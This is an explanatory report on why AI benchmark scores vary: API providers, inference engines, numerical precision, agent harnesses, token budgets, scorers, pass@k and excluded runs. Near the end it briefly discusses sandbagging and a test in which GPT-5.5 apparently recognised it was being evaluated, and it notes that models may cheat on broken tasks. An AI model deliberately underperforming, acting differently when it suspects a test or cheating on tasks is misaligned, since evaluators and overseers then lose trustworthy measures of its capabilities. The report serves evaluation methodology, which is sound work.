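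Scores differed between providers for every model, by varying amounts. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send. Others returned empty or truncated answers, in some cases because their output limit was lower than advertised. A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high". An evaluator who saw only those three scores might have concluded that extra reasoning does not help the model.

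Part of the effect came from how Epoch AI counted errors. It retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If a model answers 75% of questions correctly but 8% of its requests never get a reply, its score drops to 0.92 × 75% = 69%, although the model is no worse. Epoch AI chose this rule to compare providers, and for its published model scores it normally makes sure that no errors remain. The effect was largest for newer models. Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test a model soon after its release.

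Zhu and colleagues point out that the content filter on Microsoft's Azure service may block a request before it reaches the model, and a scorer that checks only answers may count the blocked request as a failure. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 avoided this problem by recording refusals, API errors and unreadable answers separately.

The type of API can also affect results. OpenAI offers an older interface called Chat Completions, which many other providers imitate, and a newer one called Responses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with the newer interface. MiniMax, another developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the Chat Completions format on tau-bench, where the model talks to a simulated customer. Both figures come from the developers themselves, who have an interest in getting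 customers to use their preferred interfaces.

One plausible reason for such gaps is that some interfaces mishandle the model's reasoning between requests. Ku notes that developers had to remove DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the next request but keep Kimi K2 Thinking's, so an interface that treats all models alike will handle some of them incorrectly. This should matter less on GPQA-Diamond, where each question takes a single request, than in a long conversation or coding task.

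### Inference engines and numerical precision

Pape and colleagues ran five open models on five popular *inference engines* (the programs that run a network) and on a reference implementation. They used greedy decoding and kept the weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware the same. The gap between the best and worst implementation on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points, depending on the model. On GSM8K it reached 16.6 points for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.5% on the reference implementation and 61.9% on Ollama.

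The largest gaps came mostly from hidden defaults, such as Ollama's extra token and repetition penalty, which an evaluator can correct. Other differences came from shortcuts that make the engine faster, such as prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts start with the same text. Disabling prefix caching raised one model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points in Ollama but lowered it by half a point in another engine. *Attention to Detail* (2026) also found that caching and other settings within one engine, vLLM, could shift accuracy by as much as the difference between models of different sizes, although random sampling may explain some of that shift.

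These shifts can reverse a close ranking. On the reference implementation, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GPQA-Diamond by 35.9% to 33.3%, a lead of five questions. On the engine LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model led by one question. Neither lead is large enough to show which model is better. Pape and colleagues found no engine that was best for every model. In 19 of their 20 comparisons, the order was the same as on the reference implementation.

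*Numerical precision* is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16, which saves memory but rounds more coarsely. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16. Providers may also *quantize* a model, storing its weights in an even smaller format. Two providers can therefore offer a model under the same name but run it at different precisions.

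Many papers don't say which inference engine they used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 published without code, only 36% named the engine.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

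The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the server splits up its additions, and so their order. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get slightly different probabilities because the server is busier the second time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

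Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, report a case in which the most likely word changed between two runs. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model output "have".

They also measured the effect on scores by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam had a standard deviation across the combinations of 9.2 percentage points with BF16, 5.7 points with FP16 and zero with FP32. The exam has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation with BF16 was about one point.

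Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel threads that finish at different times. Thinking Machines disputes this. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. It also argues that generating text does not normally involve operations whose order depends on which thread finishes first. The accuracy results are compatible with Thinking Machines' explanation, because Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware between runs.

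Evaluators who run their own models can remove most of this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with its improved version, compared with 26 seconds on the standard engine. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using FP32 for a single greedy run or doing several runs at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars. Evaluators who use a commercial API can usually only do repeated runs, which also show how much the score varies, unlike a single run at temperature 0.

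### What to write down

The following entries would let someone else repeat a GPQA-Diamond run as closely as their access allows.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text or "none", and any differences between models |
| Question template | Full text, including line breaks and option labels |
| Worked examples | Number, text and order, and how the evaluator chose them |
| Chat template | Version, which program applies it, and the final text for one sample question |
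| Temperature and top-p | Values sent, or "provider default", and any repetition penalty |
| Reasoning effort | Parameter and value, with the average number of reasoning tokens as a check that the setting took effect |
| Maximum output length | Limit, whether it includes reasoning, and how many answers it cut off |
| Model version | For an API, the exact identifier and dates of the requests; for open weights, the repository, revision and tokenizer version |
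| Provider | Name, any router and the provider it chose for each request, retries, and counts of errors and blocked requests |
| API type | Name and version, and whether reasoning carries over between requests |
| Inference engine | Name, version and settings such as prefix caching |
| Numerical precision | Number format, any quantization, GPU type and number, and batch size |

An outside evaluator often cannot fill in the last two rows for a commercial model. Pape and colleagues recommend recording any system fingerprint (a code that some providers return to identify the software behind a response) and repeating important evaluations later. If the provider reveals neither the model revision nor the software, the evaluator should write "not disclosed" and describe the score as a result for the test dates.

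## Recording the harness, tools, environment and budget

A GPQA-Diamond question takes one request, whereas a long coding task can take fifty, with the harness acting between requests. In published comparisons, switching the harness has changed a model's score on the same tasks by more than 40 percentage points.

### A long task, step by step

Suppose a model has to add time-zone support to the date library from the earlier example. The job takes 40 requests, and each adds the model's reply, the command it ran and the output to the history, about 3,000 tokens in total. Zhang and colleagues built three harnesses for coding tasks like this, and their published settings show how much can differ at each stage.

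The network retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend the history every time. According to Zhu and colleagues, one harness may keep actions, results and errors in separate fields, while another runs them together as a chat. The history in the example is about 120,000 tokens long after 40 requests. A harness that has to shorten it can drop the oldest messages, replace them with a summary, or store them elsewhere and retrieve the parts that look relevant.

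The minimal harness that Zhang and colleagues built sends the model every earlier step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens. The other two send at most about 32,000. They keep the recent steps, summarise the older ones, and retrieve up to five of the older ones by keyword search. Suppose the model read at step 3 that the library must still run on an old version of Python. At step 30, the minimal harness would include that requirement, although the model might overlook it among 90,000 tokens. The other two would include it only if the summary or the search had picked it up.

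The harness also sends a description of the available tools. The minimal harness describes every tool at length, while the others briefly describe the tools relevant to the task. More tools do not always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a report by Vercel, a web-hosting company, that its agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

If a model's request to edit a file is missing a closing bracket, the harness might repair the request, return an error message or prompt the model for a new reply. The minimal harness allows one malformed reply and passes on tool error messages unchanged. The other two return errors in a standard format and retry up to three times, with increasing waits, after a timeout, rate limit or network fault.

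These choices matter because tool errors are common. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search the logs of agents that had to reproduce the results of research papers. It flagged tool errors in 90% of the failed runs and 84% of the successful ones. Runs in which the agent failed to find a file and then recovered succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the other runs. This is only a correlation, since stronger models may also be better at recovering.

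The harness may check the work before submission. The minimal harness accepts an empty set of code changes, and the other two reject it. The most elaborate one also makes the model check itself at each step, checks for repeated actions and contradictions, and can return to a saved earlier state. In the example, the model might get time zones right but break leap-year handling. If the harness runs the library's existing tests before submission, the model has a chance to fix this.

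All three harnesses stop after 50 steps and limit each step to 120 seconds. The time-zone job takes 40 useful steps, so a model that wastes 11 on malformed requests and repeated searches will run out of steps before it finishes.

### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues compare the harness to the controller in a feedback system. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off in response. In their notation, s_t is the agent's state at step t, which includes the full context and any stored memory. The harness selects the part c(s_t) that the model will see. The model, written π_θ, then produces an action a_t with probabilities that depend only on that part:

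a_t ~ π_θ(· | c(s_t))

The environment returns an observation o_t, such as the output of a test. The harness combines s_t, a_t and o_t into the next state, and the loop repeats. If the harness has dropped the note about the old version of Python, the model cannot use that information unless it rereads the file.

Zhang and colleagues define three quantities that they expect to affect long tasks:

- *Stability* means that the agent does not, on average, move away from its goal. If V(s_t) is the distance between the current state and the nearest state that meets the goal, the condition is E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t).
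- *Context drift* is the difference between the current context and the initial one. They measure it as D_KL(p_t ‖ p_0), a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, where p_t is a numerical representation of the context at step t.
- *Control lag* is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the correction reaching the model. If the harness detects a failed command at step 12 and the model receives the correction at step 15, the lag is 3.

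Zhang and colleagues define all three but did not measure any of them in their experiment. They also claim that all three are properties of the harness and not of the model, which does not follow from the definitions. The next state depends on the model's action, so a stronger model could make steady progress in a harness where a weaker one goes backwards. Drift can also depend on the model, as in the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, where the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Drift is not always harmful either, because a model that has found the faulty file should have a different context from the one it started with. Control lag fits the claim best, but a harness that never detects faults has no lag to measure.

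Their main claim is that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the model does. They support this with published comparisons and a controlled experiment on three models and their three harnesses.

They also read the experiment's logs. With the minimal harness, models often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost relevant information or broke something that had worked. With the most elaborate harness, the checks caught failed edits and test commands that ran no tests. This makes the feedback explanation plausible. But the harnesses differed in many settings at once, so one cannot tell from the logs how much each setting contributed.

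### The same model in different harnesses

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), using 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. On each of two benchmarks, they compared a benchmark-specific harness with their own general-purpose harness, using 12 combinations of model and reasoning effort. The specialised harness scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and in nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, the test of reproducing research papers. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

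HAL has since added newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to its public leaderboards. The scores below are from its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, and each comes from a single run of the 50 tasks.

| Model | Better harness | Other harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 50%, $248 | 2%, $32 | 48 |
| o3, medium effort | 46%, $483 | 0%, $586 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68%, $506 | 34%, $128 | 34 |
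| GPT-5, medium effort | 46%, $163 | 12%, $58 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | 54%, $1,600 | 46%, $400 | 8 |

Zhang and colleagues identify the better harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as SWE-Agent, which is designed for editing code, and the other as HAL's general-purpose harness. The model solved 34 tasks with SWE-Agent and 17 with HAL's harness. If the trials are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 9.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap. The eight-point gap for Claude Opus 4.1 is smaller than its standard error of about 10 points.

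Claude Sonnet 4.5 also cost about four times as much with SWE-Agent as with the other harness, although HAL's figures leave out discounts for reusing cached text. Some of the 34-point difference may therefore come from a larger effective budget. Costs were much closer on CORE-Bench Hard, where HAL's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* lists scores of 44.4% for $92 with the specialised harness and 28.9% for $88 with the general-purpose one. These scores are 20 and 13 tasks out of 45, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors.

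The 0% for o3 looks more like a fault than a measure of ability, because the same model solved 23 of the tasks in the other harness and cost less there. An evaluator who gets a result like this should read the logs before publishing it.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the better harness depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

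Epoch AI reports smaller but still substantial effects on the full SWE-bench Verified. Switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, both released in 2025. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed the leading models at 96% to 97% with the simple harness mini-SWE-agent. A better harness could add at most three or four points to such scores, though a bad one could still lower them a lot.

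Zhang and colleagues also cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Both figures come from Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, so they need independent confirmation.

### Decisions the harness makes for the model

A harness can handle so much of a task that the score hardly depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this when they audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. (They are a different group from the one that proposed the controller account.) In ComtradeBench, an agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated service and submit a clean set. The service sometimes fails, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals.

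On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed downloads, requested each page, removed duplicates and totals, and submitted the result, while the model only filled in a template. Two open models of very different sizes, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, received identical scores on every version of one task.

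The group therefore tested three levels of control. At level 0, the harness does everything described above. At level 1, the harness still handles the pages and writes the final file, but the model chooses whether to retry or skip after a fault. At level 2, the model makes all these decisions and writes the cleaned records itself.

At level 2, with a new scorer that compared the submitted records with the correct ones, eight models scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to zero (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B). Changing the scorer alone did not separate the models. In a test with seven of them, the level 0 harness produced the same submission for every model, so any scorer would give them equal scores.

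The zeros need careful interpretation because level 2 also requires the model to write out a long list of records. A weak model may handle every fault correctly and then fail to write the list. Level 1 was meant to separate these two problems, but the researchers learned little from it because the models never chose to skip in 120 runs.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose a condition that evaluators can check. Let D_claimed be the set of decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test, and D_model the set that the harness leaves to the model. A score can support a claim about the model only if

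D_claimed ⊆ D_model

so that every decision in the first set is also in the second. If a benchmark is supposed to test recovery from errors but the harness handles all retries, the evaluator can either give the retries to the model or describe the score as a result for the whole system. The second option is reasonable when users will get the same harness.

Beyond ComtradeBench, the same group found that switching among the four built-in harnesses of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, changed a model's average reward by up to 0.267 and altered the ranking of models.

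A harness may give models some of the test answers. Kapoor and colleagues used a tau-bench harness that showed worked examples to models before each task, and learned from the logs that some of those examples came from the test. They had to discard the results after spending about $1,000 on the runs. Evaluators should therefore compare any examples in a harness with the test tasks before running it.

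### Budgets and compaction

OpenAI reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved the UK AI Security Institute's results on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI does not say whether the 59% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The usual reading is a relative increase, which would take a score of 20% to about 32%. An increase of 59 percentage points would take the same score to 79%.

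A short argument shows why a score at a fixed budget is a lower bound. Let T be the number of tokens a run needs to succeed, and treat T as infinite if the run would never succeed. The success rate at a budget of b tokens is then

S(b) = P(T ≤ b)

Any run that succeeds within 10 million tokens also succeeds within 100 million, so the success rate S(b) cannot fall as the token budget b grows. If a model solves 40% of its tasks with 100 million tokens, it should solve at least 40% with 200 million in the same harness, apart from chance variation.

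The argument assumes that a larger budget only moves the cut-off. If the harness shows the model how many tokens remain, a different budget may change how the model works. With a larger budget, the model may also keep editing and break a correct solution before it is scored. The argument also doesn't apply to raising the reasoning effort, which changes how the model works from the start. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy, although most of those results came from single runs.

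Evaluators can often plot success rate against token budget from one set of runs by recording how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. Suppose that, of 200 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens, 50 succeed within 10 million, 66 within 30 million and 80 within 100 million. The report can give success rates of 25%, 33% and 40% for the three budgets. Readers can then see that the curve has not levelled off, which they could not tell from the 40% alone.

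A token limit also needs a counting rule, because the harness resends the history with each request. In the time-zone example, 40 requests produce 120,000 tokens of new text. But the first request sends 3,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and so on, so the total is 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2.46 million. If the harness limits each request to 32,000 tokens, the total is about 1.1 million. A limit of two million total tokens would then end the run without the per-request limit after 36 requests but let the run with it finish. The difference can be similarly large in practice. In the coding experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used 18.9 million tokens with the minimal harness and 9.7 million with the second harness on the same tasks.

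Whether a larger budget helps can depend on how the harness handles a full context. If the model in the example can read at most 200,000 tokens at once, the history fills that space after 66 requests, when the harness has sent about 6.6 million tokens in total. If the run has to end there, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million makes no difference.

Compaction lets the run continue, and it helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's long cybersecurity tasks, as noted earlier. But it can lose a detail that the model needs later, so its effect depends on when it starts and what it keeps, neither of which is clear from a report that lists only "with compaction".

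An evaluator can also spend a budget on several short attempts instead of one long one. If each attempt costs $30 and succeeds with probability 0.05, the expected cost per success is $30 / 0.05 = $600. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success because a 5% success rate may still be worrying if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

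Cost per success can also change how two harnesses compare. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $14.88 per solved task with SWE-Agent and $7.54 with the general-purpose harness, which solved half as many tasks. The cheaper harness may still be the worse choice, because it might rarely solve the 17 extra tasks that SWE-Agent solved, even with repeated runs.

### Machines, time limits and web access

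An agent may also fail because of the machine or network. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs from three benchmarks and flag obstacles such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a software package the agent was not allowed to load.

| Benchmark | Task | Failed runs with an obstacle | Successful runs with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Finding information on the web | 56% | 2% |
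| SciCode | Writing scientific code | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research papers | 40% | 11% |

Kapoor and colleagues point out that removing one obstacle may only reveal the next, so these figures don't show that better machines would turn about half of the failures into successes. They had people check samples of some other flags, but not of this one. Epoch AI considers the environment's effect moderate compared with the harness's, unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. Its assessment differs from HAL's partly because HAL's category includes limits imposed by the harness, such as blocked packages.

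Processor speed and memory can affect a score without producing an obvious error. If the date library's tests take 130 seconds on a slow machine, a limit of 120 seconds per step stops them every time, and the model never gets results showing whether its changes work. A container with too little memory may also stop the tests. An evaluator can check for such effects by rerunning a sample of failed tasks on a larger machine with longer limits.

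A limit on total time also makes the score depend on how busy the provider is. Suppose each round takes 40 seconds for the model's reply and 20 seconds for the tools. A 30-minute limit allows 30 rounds, but only 18 if heavy traffic doubles the reply time. Running many tasks at once can cause such delays. It can also exceed the provider's rate limits. Kapoor and colleagues warn that some harnesses then fail without reporting an error, so the benchmark records a wrong answer. A limit on steps or tokens keeps slow replies from affecting the score, but it ignores speed, which may matter to users.

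Evaluators can keep search results from changing by having agents search saved content instead of the live web. Zhu and colleagues compare BrowseComp, which uses the live web, with BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents. The fourth version of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard gives every agent the same search tool, but that tool may still return different pages on different days.

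Testing on the live web is closer to how people use these agents, but the web may also contain the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents on AssistantBench came across a task's answer in an online copy of the benchmark or in a research paper, although some of the agents did not use it. Evaluators can block such sites, but Epoch AI notes that they have to keep updating the list. A fixed collection is usually better for comparing models. An evaluator who needs the live web should test all the models over the same few days and save the pages they receive.

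### Fields to record

For an open-source harness, a link to the exact version of the code and its settings covers much of the list below. For a commercial product, the evaluator can record the version, the test dates and every setting the product exposes, and write "not disclosed" for the rest.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Harness | Name, exact version, any changes to the code, and differences between models |
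| Harness prompts | Full text of instructions, worked examples and automatic messages |
| History | Format, maximum length, and whether memory carries over between tasks |
| Compaction or truncation | When it starts, what it keeps, and which model or program writes the summary |
| Tools | Names, full descriptions, and the format of results and errors |
| Malformed requests | Parser version, repairs and number of retries |
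| Division of work | Which decisions the harness makes, such as retrying, removing duplicates or submitting |
| Checks before submission | Tests or self-checks that the harness runs, and what happens when one fails |
| Stopping rule | Every condition that can end a run, and how many runs each one ended |
| Machine | Container image, processor, memory, disk space and any GPU |
| Time limits | Limits per command, step and task, and the number of tasks running at once |
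| Network access | None, fixed content or live web, with the search service, blocked sites and dates |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, attempts and money, how the evaluator counts tokens, and whether the model knows the limits |
| Use of the budget | Average tokens, time and cost per run, cost per success, and success rates at smaller budgets |

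## Recording tasks, scoring rules and excluded runs

A success rate depends on the evaluator's scorer, which determines which trials count as successes, and on their counting rules, which determine which trials belong in the total. Suppose that of 200 trials, 120 succeed, 50 fail and 30 end in some other way, such as a lost connection, a refusal or a forbidden shortcut. The success rate is 60% if those 30 count as failures, about 71% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 75% if they count as successes.

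### Benchmark versions and subsets

Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name which tasks an evaluator ran. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of what Epoch AI describes as infrastructure challenges. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% (if it failed the other 23) to 71.4% (if it solved them all).

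If the missing problems were a random sample, the expected score would stay the same. But problems that are hard to run may come from larger or older software projects, which could also make them harder to solve. A report should therefore list the missing problems, and a comparison of two models should use only problems that both attempted.

Tasks can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. Websites change, passwords expire, and maintainers correct faulty tests. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, recommend separate version labels for tasks, environments and graders. When only the grader has changed, an evaluator can rescore the saved outputs to see how much the correction affects the score.

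### Answer extraction, hidden tests and model judges

A scorer that accepts only one answer format will mark some correct answers wrong. If a model answers 150 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly but the scorer's search pattern misses ten of those answers because of their wording, the model's score falls from 75.8% to 70.7%. Evaluators can catch this by reading every response in which the scorer found no answer.

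Coding benchmarks usually run tests that the model has not seen. In the date-parsing example, a correct repair might fail because a hidden test requires a particular error message for 30 February that the bug description never mentions. OpenAI gives such unstated requirements as an example of unfair scoring. Hidden tests can also be too lenient. If none of them covers the year 1900, which was not a leap year, code that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass.

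Other benchmarks use a second model as a judge. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, uses one to extract and grade the answers. Suppose such a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time will score 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 10% = 61%, while a model that is right 90% of the time will score 86.5%. The judge's errors barely change the first score, but they shrink the gap between the models from 30 points to 25.5.

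In tau-bench, the second model plays the customer. If the simulated customer leaves out an order number, the agent may fail a task it could otherwise have completed, and rescoring the saved conversation cannot correct for this. Epoch AI warns that the choice of the second model can affect the score considerably in both kinds of benchmark. When Epoch AI compared providers on tau-bench, it used GLM-4.6 as both agent and customer through the same provider, so a provider's faults could affect either side of the conversation.

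### Wrong verdicts on computer-use tasks

Dong and colleagues measured how often recorded failures are wrong by sampling 150 public runs scored as failures, drawn from five benchmarks for agents that operate a browser or desktop computer. They concluded that the agent had failed in 122 runs, that it had completed the task in 16 but the scorer rejected the result, that seven involved broken tasks, and that five were unclear. So 23 of the 150 failing scores (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

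| Benchmark | What the scorer checks | Recorded failures | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
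| AssistantBench | Match with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

On WebArena, the scorer rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA (a test to block automated visitors) on another. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

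Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 runs independently. They disagreed on either the verdict or the type of failure in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 on which the models had agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The final labels for the remaining 46 runs come only from the two models.

The overall finding is credible because people reviewed every run on which the models disagreed. The rates for single benchmarks are much less certain. For example, five wrong verdicts out of 23 give a 95% interval of about 10% to 42%. The researchers also set a quota for each benchmark, so 15.3% is not an estimate for computer-use benchmarks in general.

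An evaluator also cannot add 15.3 points to a score, because the figure is a share of failures. If an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks and the scorer wrongly rejected 10.7% of those, the correction adds about six points. If the agent fails only ten, the same rate adds about one point. The rate is probably higher for stronger agents, because once an agent can solve every sound task, all its remaining failures come from broken tasks or faulty scorers. The audit also left out recorded successes, so it does not measure how often these scorers accept bad work.

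### Pass@1, pass@k and best-of-n

*Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

To estimate pass@k, an evaluator runs n trials of a task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n trials, and C(n − c, k) of these contain only failures. The estimate is the share of choices with at least one success:

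pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five trials, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92, whereas pass@1 is 3/10 = 0.30.

This estimator is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions of the ten trials equals the true pass@5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.30 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 0.83, but this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average. The unbiased estimator can still be imprecise, giving 0.78 for two successes in ten and 0.98 for four.

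For a benchmark, the evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average, because repeated attempts help only on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, pass@1 for the whole group is 50% and pass@5 is about 66%. Applying the formula to the overall 50% rate would give a pass@5 of 97%, because it would treat every task as one the model might solve on the next attempt.

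In *best-of-n*, the system makes n attempts, a selection rule picks one, and the scorer judges only that one. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.30. Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is then 0.83. Best-of-5 reaches that rate only if the rule always picks a correct attempt when there is one. If the rule picks a correct attempt in 80% of those cases, the success rate is about 0.67, and if it picks at random, the rate is 0.30.

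Pass@k therefore supports claims about someone who can recognise a success, such as an attacker who knows when they have broken into a system, while selected best-of-n supports claims about the answer a user receives. The report should state what information the selector uses, because the selector is part of the setup. If the selector runs the hidden tests, which an ordinary user doesn't have, best-of-n becomes pass@n.

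### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* also recommends reporting the *expected cost per success* alongside the success rate, and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. Irregular sells AI evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure these risks, but the calculation is easy to check.

In one of its cybersecurity challenges, a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Across all runs, the average cost was $3.81, so the expected cost per success was $3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224. The successful runs averaged only $2.87 because they ended as soon as the model reached the goal. Reporting only that figure would leave out the cost of the failed runs.

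A cost per success is uncertain when it is based on few successes. If the 1.7% came from two successes in 120 runs, for example, a 95% interval for the success rate would be about 0.2% to 5.9%, and the cost per success could be between about $65 and $1,900. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests giving token counts as well.

The measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is less useful when a failed attempt would alert the defender, because the chance of success within the first few attempts then matters more than the cost. If no run succeeds, the report should say how much the evaluator spent before stopping, because failure after $10,000 is better evidence of a limit than failure after $2.

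### Errors, refusals and broken tasks

Whether a trial without a clear result should count as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A timeout is a failure if the claim includes the time limit. If a slow provider caused the timeout, or the trial ended in an API error, the evaluator should usually run the trial again. The exception is a claim about the reliability of the whole service, because users would experience these problems too.

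The rule for repeating trials has to depend on whether a fault occurred, not on the score. Suppose an evaluator gets 120 successes in 200 trials and repeats all 80 failures "in case something went wrong". With the same 60% chance of success, about 48 of the repeats would succeed, raising the score to about 84%. The evaluator would then be reporting pass@2 as pass@1.

*Refusals* count as failures if the claim is about how well a product serves its users. If the claim is about dangerous capabilities, they are closer to missing data. But a success rate that leaves them out can mislead if the model mostly attempted the easier tasks. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. Testing a version of the model that refuses less is better still. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

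Evaluators should remove a broken task from every model's results, not only from those of the model that exposed the fault. They usually find such tasks by reading failed runs, but they should also check the successful runs of the same task, because a model that passes a task nobody could solve honestly may have cheated.

A model may also fail on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. The scorer records this as an ordinary failure, so evaluators need other evidence to detect it. According to OpenAI, the evaluation organisation Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But its reasoning showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

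### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

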